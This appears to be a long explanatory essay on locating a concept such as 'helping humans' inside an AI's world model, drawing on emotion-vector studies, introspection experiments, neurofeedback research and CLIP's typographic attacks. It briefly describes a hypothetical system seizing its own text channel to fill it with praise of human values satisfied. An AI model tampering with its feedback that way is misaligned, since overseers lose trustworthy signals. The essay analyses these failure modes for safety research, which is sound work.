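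The later layers also reflected negation. In the early layers, "feeling" an emotion and "not feeling" it produced similar activity at the emotion word. By the late layers, the activity for the negated version had dropped to nearly zero. The team did most of its work about two-thirds of the way through the network, where the vectors reflect this kind of context.

I would give the Tylenol result more weight than the other checks because of a comparison in *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026). Barenholtz replaced the language model with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur near which others. Each story is represented by the average of its words' vectors, which discards word order and is computed without running the text through a network. On stories about 12 emotions, written by another model under the same ban on naming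 them, this method assigned 41–51% of new stories to the right emotion, compared with about 8% for guessing.

A story that avoids the word "desperate" can still mention evictions, arrests or pawn shops. Barenholtz also tried comments that people had written online, and removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym hardly affected how well the method worked. So success on stories that never name the emotion is weak evidence for anything beyond vocabulary. But averaged word vectors can barely distinguish the Tylenol prompts, because their wording hardly changes, and Barenholtz does not dispute the results on those prompts.

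### Whose idea of the emotion

Even if Claude's vectors represent emotions, they come from stories and may also reflect the conventions of storytelling. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that confounds from the stories probably remain, and that vectors obtained this way "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion".

Researchers have since repeated the study on open models, which helps to separate the concept from the way Claude writes about it. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) used the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. Claude wrote a new set of 205,200 stories, and Gemma only read them. Hollowell checked 300 of the stories by hand and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. In one of the other two, a character meant to be perplexed seemed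 guilty.

The emotions had much the same arrangement in Gemma as in Claude. In both models, the vectors differed most along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant, which accounted for about 27% of the variation. Positions along this axis correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude. Seeing the request or writing the stories can't explain Gemma's arrangement, because Gemma did neither. But much of the arrangement was already present in Gemma's fixed vectors for individual tokens, before any layer of the network had run, which fits Barenholtz's result.

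Hollowell then looked at the tokens in unrelated text where each vector was most active. For about half of the vectors, the strongest token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a word like "the". Many of the numerals belonged to placeholders that had replaced people's names. A patent for a combustion engine was among the strongest passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". For random directions, the share of such tokens was even higher, at 66%, so part of the problem is that extreme values often occur on unrelated tokens whatever the direction. Hollowell concludes that the vectors find emotional passages, but the single strongest token is a poor guide to where the emotion is.

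The result for fear is more worrying. Hollowell took sixteen vectors for words such as "frightened", "scared" and "unnerved" and collected the 20 strongest passages for each. These 320 results contained only 72 distinct peaks, and Hollowell describes the group as behaving like "a single racing-heart detector". This may be because Claude's instructions ruled out the emotion word and asked for physical sensations, and a pounding heart is the obvious way to write fear without naming it. Someone who quietly dreads opening a letter from the tax office is also afraid, but might barely register on these vectors.

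Results can also depend on which model writes the examples. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories per emotion. Both models then read both sets. Pleasantness could be found in both models with either set, and its correlation with human ratings peaked between 0.72 and 0.83. The results for arousal, meaning how intense or activated an emotion is, depended on which model wrote the stories. The correlation reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma when they read Gemma's stories, but no more than 0.21 in either when they read Apertus's, so Apertus did worse with its own stories. The team guesses that Gemma's stories varied more in intensity.

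The stories a model writes about a concept depend partly on how well it writes and which clichés it tends to use. This makes them a less reliable guide to the model's own idea of the concept, which was one reason for having it produce the examples. A model may have learned far more about fear than it puts into a one-paragraph story.

### Telling a model what to think about

Herd's version doesn't use stories. Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher who also worked on the emotion study, had already tried something similar. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey told Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey had a vector for each word and measured how closely the models' activations matched it during the copying.

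The match with "aquariums" rose while Claude Opus 4.1 was writing a sentence about something else, and it spiked on certain tokens. The aquarium pattern had faded by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on what the model wrote. All the models Lindsey tested represented the chosen word more strongly than unrelated words.

But the prompt contained the word "aquariums", so the recording might show only that the model had read it. Lindsey therefore also told the models not to think about aquariums. Every model represented aquariums less strongly than when told to think about them, although both prompts contained the word. The difference was much smaller, or absent, between positive and negative remarks that just mentioned the word, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The instruction to think evidently had an effect beyond that of mentioning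 the word.

Most models represented the word above the baseline even when told not to think about it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares prompts that simply mention a concept, prompts that ask the model to suppress it, and prompts where it is absent. The concept was easiest to recover from the activations after a simple mention and somewhat harder when the model was asked to suppress it, but much easier in both cases than when it was absent. A programmer who compared "think about helping humans" with a prompt about something else would therefore record the effects of both the thought and the words. Subtracting the activations recorded for "don't think about helping humans" should remove much of the effect of the words.

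*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) repeated the copying task on 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. Every model could strengthen a concept on request. Nearly all could also adjust it by degrees, so that asking for intensity 4 out of 4 produced a stronger pattern than asking for 1. Most could bring the concept down to its normal level when told not to think about it. Lindsey saw less complete suppression in most Claude models.

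These results help in choosing when to record. The instructed concept was strongest on punctuation and words like "the", mostly in the second half of the network. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that copying a content word takes up most of the activation, leaving less room for the concept than a comma does. An easy accompanying task should also give a cleaner recording. The same team had Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials while thinking about a concept, and made the problems harder until its accuracy fell from 96% to 11%. The concept still stood out on most of the problems, but less clearly as they got harder, because the patterns for concepts nobody had mentioned became stronger too.

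More capable models were not better at this. In most model families, the newer versions scored lower on the team's overall measure of control, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored highest. So a brain-like AGI might not be good at holding a thought on request, even if it were good at everything else.

A bigger difference from Herd's plan is that both teams already had a vector for each concept. Kowalski and colleagues made theirs by giving the model a request such as "Tell me about bread", recording its activation at the end of the request, and subtracting the average for unrelated words. The experiments show that an instruction can activate a pattern that is already known, but Herd's programmers would still be trying to find the pattern, with nothing to compare the recording against. Lindsey also cautions that the vectors may carry meanings other than the intended one.

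A system told to think about helping humans could picture a nurse, think of the word "help", or recall a time when it was useful. It would also be obeying a human, and might regard this as helping, a complication that doesn't arise with bread. Subtracting a recording made while the system is told "don't think about helping" might not remove the part that comes from obeying, because a system that follows that instruction is obeying too.

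Programmers could ask the system what it had been thinking about, but current models don't report this reliably. Lindsey added concept vectors to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can notice that something is odd without reliably knowing what it is. When they don't know, they tend to make up a common, concrete concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces noticing and naming to largely separate mechanisms inside the network. A system that answered "I was thinking about helping" might be right, but it could also give that answer just because the programmers had told it to think about helping.

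### A recipe for "helping humans"

Nobody has published a full attempt to evoke "helping humans" in this way. Adapting the emotion study would go roughly as follows:

1. Choose comparison concepts that overlap with helping, such as obeying, pleasing, thanking, rescuing and trading, along with others that have nothing to do with it.
2. Have the system write stories for every concept on the same set of topics, without using the concept's name. Have other systems and some people write stories too, and check a sample by hand.
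3. Record the system's activations at every layer as it reads the finished stories, with the requests left out.
4. Average the recordings for each concept, subtract the average across all the concepts, and remove the main directions of variation in neutral text.
5. Separately, record the system while it copies sentences and thinks about helping humans, subtract a recording made when it has been told not to, and see whether the result points in a similar direction.

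Recording at every layer is a precaution, because the programmers would not know in advance where to look in a new kind of system. In Apertus, van der Ben and colleagues found almost no sign of pleasantness in the first half of the network. In Gemma-4-E4B, the signs were strong early on and then, with Apertus's stories, nearly vanished two layers after their peak.

The two recordings in the recipe are useful because they have different faults. A direction from the stories could also reflect plots and clichés, while one from the copying task could also reflect the instruction. If the two directions agree, neither fault is likely to explain what they share. Both could still misrepresent helping in the same way, for instance if the system represents gratitude whenever it represents help.

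The choice of comparison concepts would strongly affect the result. In the toy network, the comparison stories averaged (1, 1, 1), which left a large thanks component in the direction. If the programmers had included enough stories about gratitude to bring that average to (1, 3, 1), the difference would have been (3, 0, 1), and cleaning would have left (3, 0, 0), a direction for help alone. But they would have known to do this only if they had already recognized thanks as a problem.

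Comparison concepts can also make a direction look more specific than it is. Barenholtz discusses a study that looked for a pain direction in 25 language models. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the similarity between the pain and fear directions was 0.58 against a neutral baseline. It was only 0.12 after subtracting a set of controls that included sentences about fear and other negative emotions, partly because fear itself had been subtracted. Likewise, if the programmers subtract obedience, their "helping" direction will probably look unlike obedience, and that difference wouldn't be evidence that the system represents the two separately.

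The stories also need more variety than a model is likely to supply unprompted. It might write hundreds about nurses and kindly neighbours, and few about a building inspector who closes an unsafe school. The programmers could ask for stories about help that nobody notices, help the recipient resents, and help that consists of refusing a request. But each of those instructions makes the examples reflect the programmers' idea of helping more and the system's less.

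Helping may be harder to isolate than a vivid emotion because it is so common in ordinary writing. In Gemma, Hollowell compared how active each vector was on its own stories and on ordinary text. The gap was almost four standard deviations for distinctive states such as "playful" and "sleepy", but less than 1.2 for "troubled" and "upset", probably because mild distress is also common in ordinary writing.

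Programmers would know less about what they were recording in a brain-like AGI than in a language model. A language model processes text one token at a time, so researchers can match every activation to a word. A brain-like AGI would keep thinking between words, and could read a story about a nurse while thinking mostly about how hospitals get their electricity. Its programmers would need many recordings and would have to hope that the unrelated thoughts averaged out. They would also need its cooperation for anything beyond reading, which is another reason to do this early.

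The Tylenol prompt suggests a way to check the resulting direction. Suppose a woman's back hurts, her neighbour gives her some Tylenol, and she takes it and thanks him. The programmers then change only the dose, from 500 milligrams to 20,000. The second version should score much lower on a direction that represents helping, since the neighbour has poisoned her. If the score barely changes, the direction probably represents giving, kindness or being thanked.

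## Finding imagined concepts in human brains

In Byrnes's plan, the programmers would record a pattern while the system watches or reads about people helping, but the critic would have to apply the new valence later, when the system imagines a plan. If the system represents imagined help differently from help it sees, the edit might raise the valence of watching help without affecting the system's plans. Neuroscientists have compared seeing and imagining in human brains, and a few have then attached a reward to a pattern they found.

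### Neurons that respond to seeing and imagining

Some people with severe epilepsy have electrodes in their brains for a week or two while doctors look for the source of their seizures. These electrodes can also record the activity of single neurons, so patients sometimes volunteer for experiments. Kreiman, Koch and Fried (2000), in *Imagery neurons in the human brain*, recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain important for memory. The patients looked at two pictures for a second each, then closed their eyes and imagined one or the other as high and low tones alternated every three seconds.

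According to Bower's news report *Brain sets sights on mind's eye*, 14 of nearly 300 neurons in nine patients responded similarly when a patient saw a picture and when the patient imagined it. Another 28 responded only to seeing and 7 only to imagining. By the time of Kreiman's 2002 thesis, *On the neuronal activity in the human brain*, the sample had grown to 429 neurons in 15 patients. Of these neurons, 54 were selective for a category of seen pictures, such as faces or animals, and 31 for a category of imagined pictures. Twenty-two were in both groups, and 20 of those preferred the same category whether it was seen or imagined. One of them, in a woman's amygdala, fired more when she saw or imagined animals, but not for anything else she saw or imagined.

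A neuron that responds during both seeing and imagining nearly always responds to the same kind of thing in each. But of the 54 neurons with a preference among seen pictures, only 20 (37%) had the same preference in imagination.

Kreiman could not directly check that patients were imagining anything. He decided against asking questions that call for a mental picture, such as whether Madonna's eyes are green, because understanding and answering a question produces brain activity of its own, and by the fifth question about one picture a patient might answer from memory. Instead, patients described the pictures afterwards, and the team discarded the trials (under 5%) in which patients could not remember or visualise them. The neurons' responses are better evidence. If the patients had been ignoring the tones, it would be hard to explain why a neuron that responded more strongly to pictures of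 animals responded again just when the tone was the cue to imagine an animal.

Moran Cerf and colleagues later had patients control such neurons on purpose, in *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (2010). They first found four neurons in each patient, each of which responded to a different picture. The patient saw one of the pictures, such as one of Jennifer Aniston, and then an equal blend of that picture and another, such as one of James Brolin. The patient then tried to bring out Aniston by thinking about her. A computer updated the blend every tenth of a second according to which neurons were firing faster.

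*An extension of the localist representation theory* reports that patients succeeded in 596 of 864 attempts (69%), with 202 failures and 66 timeouts. The target won about three times as often as its rival. They should have won about equally often if thinking had made no difference, although having just seen the target may have given it an advantage. Koch says in Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought* that an instruction such as "think of Clinton" excites the neurons for Clinton and suppresses those for Bush. If a brain-like AGI worked this way, a recording of it thinking about helping would partly reflect whatever it was suppressing.

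Neuroscientists use programs called decoders to read content from brain activity, the same job a probe does. *Selective visual attention to drive cognitive brain–machine interfaces* points out that this decoder had very little to work out, with only four neurons. Success meant that one neuron had become more active or the others less. As in the experiments where researchers told language models to think about bread, the researchers here started from patterns they had already identified.

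### How closely imagining matches seeing

In April 2026, Varun Wadia and colleagues published a much more detailed comparison, which Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026) describes. They recorded from the ventral temporal cortex, a region people use to recognise objects, while 16 patients with epilepsy looked at 500 pictures of everyday things. To describe each picture in numbers, the team passed it through AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and condensed the network's activations into 50 features. *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects in human ventral temporal cortex*, the team's paper, reports that about 80% of the neurons that responded to pictures used what it calls an axis code. Roughly, such a neuron fires in proportion to a weighted sum of the features:

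firing rate ≈ baseline + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₅₀f₅₀

This is the same calculation as for a direction, except that the weights apply to a picture's features and the score is one neuron's firing rate. Once the researchers had the weights for many neurons, they could work backwards from their firing rates to the features of whatever the patient was looking at.

They then asked some of the patients to imagine some of the same objects. About 40% of the tuned neurons became active again and followed the same weights. This part of the study covered only 107 tuned neurons from six patients, but that was enough for the researchers to guess what someone was imagining. Simons Foundation's *Seeing and imagining are handled by the same brain cells* (2026) reports that their guesses were right or close. The near misses included a different picture of headphones, and a pot instead of a teacup.

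The team noticed that wrong guesses tended to have the right basic shape, much as a pot resembles a teacup. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, add that a visual code explained brain activity during imagery better than a code based on meaning. This makes helping hard to find this way, because it has no typical shape. Bandaging a knee and paying off a stranger's debt online look almost nothing alike.

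Meaning does show up in coarser recordings such as functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. Mitchell and Cusack (2016), in *Semantic and emotional content of imagined representations in human occipitotemporal cortex*, used fMRI to compare brain activity for two imagined objects with activity for 200 seen ones, chosen so that their sensory, semantic and emotional properties were not correlated. The imagined objects could produce clear semantic and emotional patterns, but their clarity depended on the object and on how the person imagined things.

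The match between seeing and imagining also varies across the brain. Saha Roy, Breedlove and colleagues (2025), in *A transformation from vision to imagery in the human brain*, estimated the rule that turns activity for a seen picture into activity for the same picture when someone imagines it. In early visual cortex, which handles the first stages of vision, the rule weakened the activity, halved the number of independent dimensions along which it varied, and reoriented the remaining ones. If imagining were just faint seeing, the rule would only weaken the activity. The imagery dimensions captured only 25–50% of the variation in activity for seen pictures.

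Programmers would therefore want to find the parts of a world model that represent a concept similarly when the system sees it and when it imagines it. *Multivariate cross-classification* describes a simple method for this. It reports that a classifier trained on brain activity from people looking at the letters X and O could then tell which letter people were imagining. By analogy, programmers could train a classifier on the world model's activity while the system watches people help, then test it on the activity while the system plans to help.

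A system need not confuse seeing with imagining just because they share a pattern. Fleming and Dijkstra note that Wadia's team could tell from a small number of neurons whether a patient was seeing an object or imagining it. Nobody knows how the brain tells the two apart, but programmers would have to understand this if they wanted a system to prefer real help to imagined help.

### Rewarding a pattern in someone's brain

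Decoded neurofeedback is the closest anyone has come to trying Byrnes's plan on people. Participants lie in a scanner while a decoder checks their brain activity for a chosen pattern, and they earn a reward when it appears. Nobody tells them what the pattern represents. In one early experiment, researchers used electric shocks to make participants afraid of certain images, then reduced the physical fear response to one image by rewarding its brain pattern. But to find that pattern, the researchers first had to show participants the image repeatedly. *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* calls this a fundamental problem for treatment.

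Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears*, avoided this problem by using recordings of other people's brains. Thirty people each looked at 3,600 pictures in about an hour, 90 for each of 30 kinds of animal and 10 kinds of object. The researchers recorded activity in about 1,000 voxels of each person's ventral temporal cortex.

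A decoder trained on one person's brain won't work directly on another's, because their voxels don't correspond neatly. To address this, the researchers used hyperalignment, which finds the rotation, shift and scaling that best line up people's responses to the same categories. Suppose each person has two voxels, with activity measured relative to its average. In one person a dog produces (2, 0) and a chair (0, 1), while in another a dog produces (0, 2) and a chair (−1, 0). A quarter turn, which changes (x, y) to (−y, x), converts the first person's responses into the second's. If a snake produces (2, 1) in the first person, it should produce (−1, 2) in the second, even if the second person has never looked at a picture of a snake.

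For each target animal, the team computed the alignment from the other 39 categories. They then mapped 29 "surrogate" participants' responses to the target into the remaining person's voxels and trained a decoder on them. These decoders were right 82.4% of the time on that person's own responses, which the researchers had set aside, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary decoders trained on the person's own brain responses were right only 71.7% of the time, probably because they had far less data.

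Seventeen of the participants, who were highly afraid of at least two of the animals, then trained for five days. A computer chose one feared animal as the target and kept another for comparison, without telling the participants or the experimenters which was which. On each trial the participant spent six seconds trying to "activate a pattern in their brain", then saw a disc whose size depended on how strongly the decoder detected the target, and earned more money for bigger discs.

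After the training, pictures of the target animal produced a weaker response in the amygdala, which is involved in reactions to threat, and a smaller change in the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. Responses to the comparison animal hardly changed. The effects were about as large as those of exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear. When the researchers asked which of two animals had been the target, participants were right 47% of the time, no better than guessing.

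The training did not change how afraid people said they were. It also seems to have involved only part of the brain's usual response to seeing a snake. When people looked at the target animal, activity in several other regions, including the amygdala, rose and fell with the decoder's score. During the training, this link was mostly limited to visual areas. Participants had apparently learned to produce something like the look of the animal without the fear that normally comes with it.

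In *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (2024), Cushing, Lau and colleagues tried the method on people with diagnosed phobias of at least two animals. These participants saw happy human faces in place of the animals they feared, so the team built their decoders entirely from other people's brain data. The team planned for 30 participants but could analyse only 18 because of the pandemic.

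The average amygdala response, on the scanner's scale, fell from 0.50 to −0.10 for the target animal and from 0.31 to −0.13 for the comparison animal. The difference between the two drops was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the comparison response fell about three-quarters as much, and the two responses were nearly the same afterwards. Without a separate placebo group, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from rewarding the right pattern. Reported fear did not change here either, and the skin test could not show a reduction because these participants had no measurable skin response to begin with.

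Cushing and colleagues also question an older claim that activity in some visual areas reveals how afraid someone is. Decoders can find the same signal using brain data from people who aren't afraid of the animals. The signal may reflect features that commonly feared animals share, which would make it only a correlate of fear.

These experiments give Byrnes's plan some support, since rewarding a pattern in a brain changed automatic reactions to the thing it represents. But the programmers would want the system's considered judgements of help to become more favourable too. Editing a critic would be a far stronger intervention than paying someone for bigger discs, so it might change those judgements, but these results don't show that it would.

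### From activity back to thought

The phobic participants reported earning their rewards by thinking about their families, doing mental arithmetic or imagining roller coaster rides. None mentioned either feared animal, yet the decoder scored the target animal well above the comparison animal. Either the participants were representing the target animal without knowing it, or some of these thoughts produce brain activity that resembles the pattern for that animal.

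In neuroscience, reverse inference means concluding from brain activity that a particular mental process is taking place. In 2006, Russell Poldrack argued that many such inferences are invalid. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention, as *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025) points out. Many papers also treated activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict. *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts how researchers later found that effort activates the same region even without conflict.

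*Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* sets out the inference using Bayes' rule:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

The snake decoder shows how much depends on P(process), which is how common the process was to begin with. Suppose its 82.4% accuracy applies equally to snakes and to everything else. In a test where half the trials involve snakes, a positive result is right 82.4% of the time. Now suppose the decoder runs all day on someone who thinks about snakes in one moment out of a hundred. In 1,000 moments there are 10 with a snake, of which it detects about 8.24. It also gives a false alarm in 17.6% of the other 990, or about 174.24:

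P(snake | positive) = 8.24 / (8.24 + 174.24) ≈ 0.045

About 19 out of 20 positives would be false. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, the share of true positives would rise to 45%. Reverse inference, which infers a mental process from brain activity, can therefore work when few other processes produce that activity, or when the task makes the process likely. *When fixing problems kills personal development* calls rejecting all such inferences too pessimistic.

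Programmers looking for "helping humans" could make the same mistake. A pattern might do very well on a collection of stories, half of which involve help, then be wrong most of the time in the system's everyday thinking. The calculation also treats false alarms as accidents, but a system that placed a high valence on the pattern would favour any plan that activated it, including plans that didn't involve helping humans.

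A decoder will use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the researchers meant to study it. *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category in human visual cortex* (2024) reports recordings from neurons in people looking at pictures in which shape and category varied separately. The study's decoders could reliably identify the category even from data that encoded only shape.

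Differences in difficulty and reaction time can confound a decoder in the same way. In *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex*, people had to remember either locations or shapes. They were right 80% of the time for locations and took 1,374 milliseconds to respond, compared with 77% and 1,435 milliseconds for shapes. A decoder meant to distinguish the two kinds of memory could instead detect which task was slightly harder. To guard against this, the researchers used only correct trials, looked at brain activity about 13 seconds before the response, and removed differences in the overall strength of that activity.

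Researchers can also remove the effect of reaction time statistically and see which signals remain. *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition* (2026) reports that signals for both reward and difficulty remained. Programmers would need similar precautions if, for example, their stories about helping were easier to follow than the comparison stories.

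### What would differ in an AI

Programmers could repeat a trial exactly by restoring a saved copy of the system, then change one word and run it again, and they would have a complete recording each time. Exact repetition isn't possible with a patient, who gets tired and remembers the first attempt. Programmers could also run enough trials to measure how often a pattern gives false alarms across a huge range of situations, as long as they could tell which situations really involved helping.

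Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues knew to look in the ventral temporal cortex because it does much the same job in everyone. AIs with different designs have no such region in common, and two networks with the same design may still store a concept in different neurons if they were trained separately. Copies of one system, however, start out identical, so a pattern from one would carry over to another until they had learned different things.

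Hyperalignment might still help with unrelated systems, since it needs only their responses to the same examples. But it works by rotating, shifting and uniformly scaling activations, which leaves their relative distances unchanged, and Gröger and colleagues found much weaker evidence that networks agree on distances than on neighbours. Programmers who mapped a "helping" pattern from a well-understood system onto an unrelated one might therefore get a nearby concept instead, such as obeying or pleasing.

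## Using a word to find what it refers to

Neuroscientists looking for "snake" in the brain can start with a picture of a snake, but no picture is typical of helping. But a system that understands speech has connected the word "helping" to something in its world model, so programmers could say the word and record what becomes active. Researchers use the term "language grounding" for the connection between words and what they refer to.

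Byrnes suggests using a phrase to find a concept by recording the system while characters in videos say "human flourishing". A transcript shows when the phrase is spoken, so nobody has to judge which scenes show people flourishing. In Herd's example, an alien would learn "kindness" more easily if it knew some English. He expects goals chosen through language to hold up fairly well in new situations because the surrounding words help fix what each word means, but he concedes that the meaning can still shift as the system learns.

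To be used to find what it refers to, a word has to be connected to something other than more words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. A person who already spoke another language might manage it, much as codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts, but a person with no first language would find only meaningless strings defined by other meaningless strings. Harnad proposed grounding a basic stock of words in the senses. A learner who can recognise horses and stripes, and knows the words for them, can then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

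*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that people born blind learn about the appearance of things through language, so a learner doesn't have to ground every word directly. A brain-like AGI with cameras could ground "horse" much as Harnad describes. "Helping" would take a longer chain of descriptions, because people's needs have no particular appearance. The programmers also have a grounding problem, because they can't read the system's activations, and the word "helping" is one of the few things they share with it.

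### One space for words and the world

In 2019 the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner described a way to turn such a word into a goal, mainly to explain what was wrong with the idea. One network compresses sensory experience into an abstract state, and another compresses sentences into the same kind of state. Each learns by reconstructing its own data from the compressed version. Training also uses some sentences paired with real situations, so that a situation and its description end up with similar states. The designers then type in something like "human values satisfied", and the system chooses actions that bring the world closer to the state for that sentence.

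Steiner hoped that language would keep the system from forming alien concepts. An image classifier might learn to recognise dogs by the texture of their fur, then miss a hairless dog and mistake a fur coat for a dog. If training pushes the system to form a concept wherever people have a word, it is more likely to pick out dogs rather than fur.

A commenter objected that the system would try to control the text it received, and Steiner agreed that this was a serious problem. The paired sentences come from someone typing at a keyboard, so the most accurate way to predict them is to model the keyboard. A system that broke into its own text channel and filled it with "Human values are highly satisfied" would fit what it had learned from the pairs. Steiner's partial answer was that the unpaired data counteracts this, because people writing ordinary English would describe that situation with a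 sentence about an AI guarding its text channel.

### Four things in one recording

A system that fills its text channel with praise has the words and lacks what they describe. Byrnes's recording could lead to the same mistake. When a character in a video says "helping", the system may represent several things at once:

- the word itself, as a sound or, in subtitles, a spelling
- the act of saying it
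- the idea of helping
- an instance of helping, if somebody on screen is doing it

The programmers want to find the idea of helping, in a form that also responds to instances of it. But people seldom say they are helping while they do it. "Can you help me?" comes before any help, and "nobody helped" means there was none. If the programmers average over thousands of moments when someone uses the word, all of those moments will include the word, but only some will include an instance of helping. The average could therefore represent the word better than it represents helping.

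### The apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, comes close to the shared space Steiner imagined. OpenAI trained it on images and their captions from the internet. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training moves the lists for an image and its caption closer together.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons on the image side that respond both to a thing and to its written name. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, one of them responds to a spider, the printed word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe also respond to a person's face, written name and spoken name, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*

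This leads CLIP to make odd mistakes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that if someone puts a handwritten note saying "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as an iPod. Goh and colleagues also printed "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

They then tried other words on 1,000 images each. Without added text, CLIP classified 74.2% of the images correctly. With "trash" printed over them, it classified them as "waste container" 95.4% of the time, though the letters changed less than 8% of the pixels. The word "shark" produced "great white shark" 62.2% of the time. Even "meow" produced "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time, so a word doesn't have to name a thing to count as evidence of it.

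*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the confusion with the Stroop test, in which people see a word such as "red" in blue ink and have to name the colour of the ink. People are slower and make more mistakes when the two conflict. On 90 conflicting images, CLIP picked the right word 97.8% of the time but the right ink colour only about 20% of the time. Scrambling the letters into nonsense raised its accuracy on ink colour to about 78%. The scrambled text still contained letter shapes, so the meaning of the word had caused most of the errors.

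The same team looked for directions in CLIP's activations that stood for the word and for the ink colour. The word directions were stronger and easier to separate. Steering along them reliably changed whether CLIP favoured the word or the ink colour, while steering along the colour directions had much less effect. Programmers who took the strongest pattern in a recording might well end up with the word instead of the colour.

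### Newer models

More capable models make this mistake less often. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Each model had to choose between the object and the word. Across 99 models roughly similar to CLIP, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than on the same photographs with the word blotted out. Accuracy fell only from 99.48% to 96.82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and from 99.31% to 91.13% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Those two models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's best models probably do better.

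A model can answer correctly even when patterns inside it confuse the word with the object. The team also tested several versions of LLaVA, an open model that combines a language model with one of OpenAI's CLIP image networks. The image network alone scored 33.85%, while LLaVA scored 58.00% with a 13-billion-parameter language model and 84.85% with a 34-billion-parameter one. The larger language model evidently identified the object from activations in which the word often dominated. Byrnes's programmers would edit the valence of a pattern. If they took that pattern from an early stage of processing, it could be badly confused even in a system that always answered correctly.

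Many current models still contain CLIP image networks with this weakness, according to *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026). Telling a model to ignore the text has mixed results. In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026), misleading labels lowered ordinary models' accuracy to 48.31%, while an image model that accepts instructions did considerably better with the prompt "Ignoring text, what is the object?" But Teker and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL, an open model from 2024, named the ink colour correctly 60.0% of the time when asked only for the colour and 31.1% when also told to ignore the word. They suspect that mentioning the word drew attention to it.

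CLIP represents an object and a misleading label in the same picture more separately than its answers suggest. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained one probe to identify the object from CLIP's activations and another to identify the label. Information about the object built up gradually from layer to layer. Information about the label appeared abruptly in the second half of the network, and by the last layer the label probe was right more than 99% of the time. Much of the label information came through a few attention heads, components that gather information from different parts of the image. Switching off at most a tenth of the heads improved accuracy on mislabelled pictures by up to 22% and reduced it on ordinary ones by less than 1%.

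### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

Even if the programmers manage to separate the word from what it refers to, they still have to know what it refers to. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the speaker could have meant an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing at the animal doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at its present stage.

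The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the native expression for "is the same as". A suitable change to that translation makes the answers fit rabbit parts as well as rabbits. Quine concluded that no evidence about what people say and do would settle which of these "gavagai" refers to, and that there was no further fact to discover.

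Most of the mistakes that worry Byrnes's programmers are more ordinary than this. Someone who hears "helping" while a nurse bandages a knee might take it to mean bandaging, nursing or being kind. More uses of the word will rule these out, because people also help by lending money or giving directions. But more examples wouldn't distinguish a rabbit from its undetached parts, because the two are always in the same place. Quine's alternatives could still matter for a goal. A system that valued the number of rabbits would prefer ten rabbits that each live for a month to one that lives for a year, while a system that valued rabbit stages would prefer the one.

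Children narrow down the meanings of words by hearing them in many situations. In 2008 Linda Smith and Chen Yu showed infants of 12 and 14 months two unfamiliar objects at a time and played two made-up words. Nothing in a single trial indicated which word went with which object, but over 30 trials each of the six words was always played with its own object in view. After less than four minutes, the infants looked longer at the right object when they heard a word.

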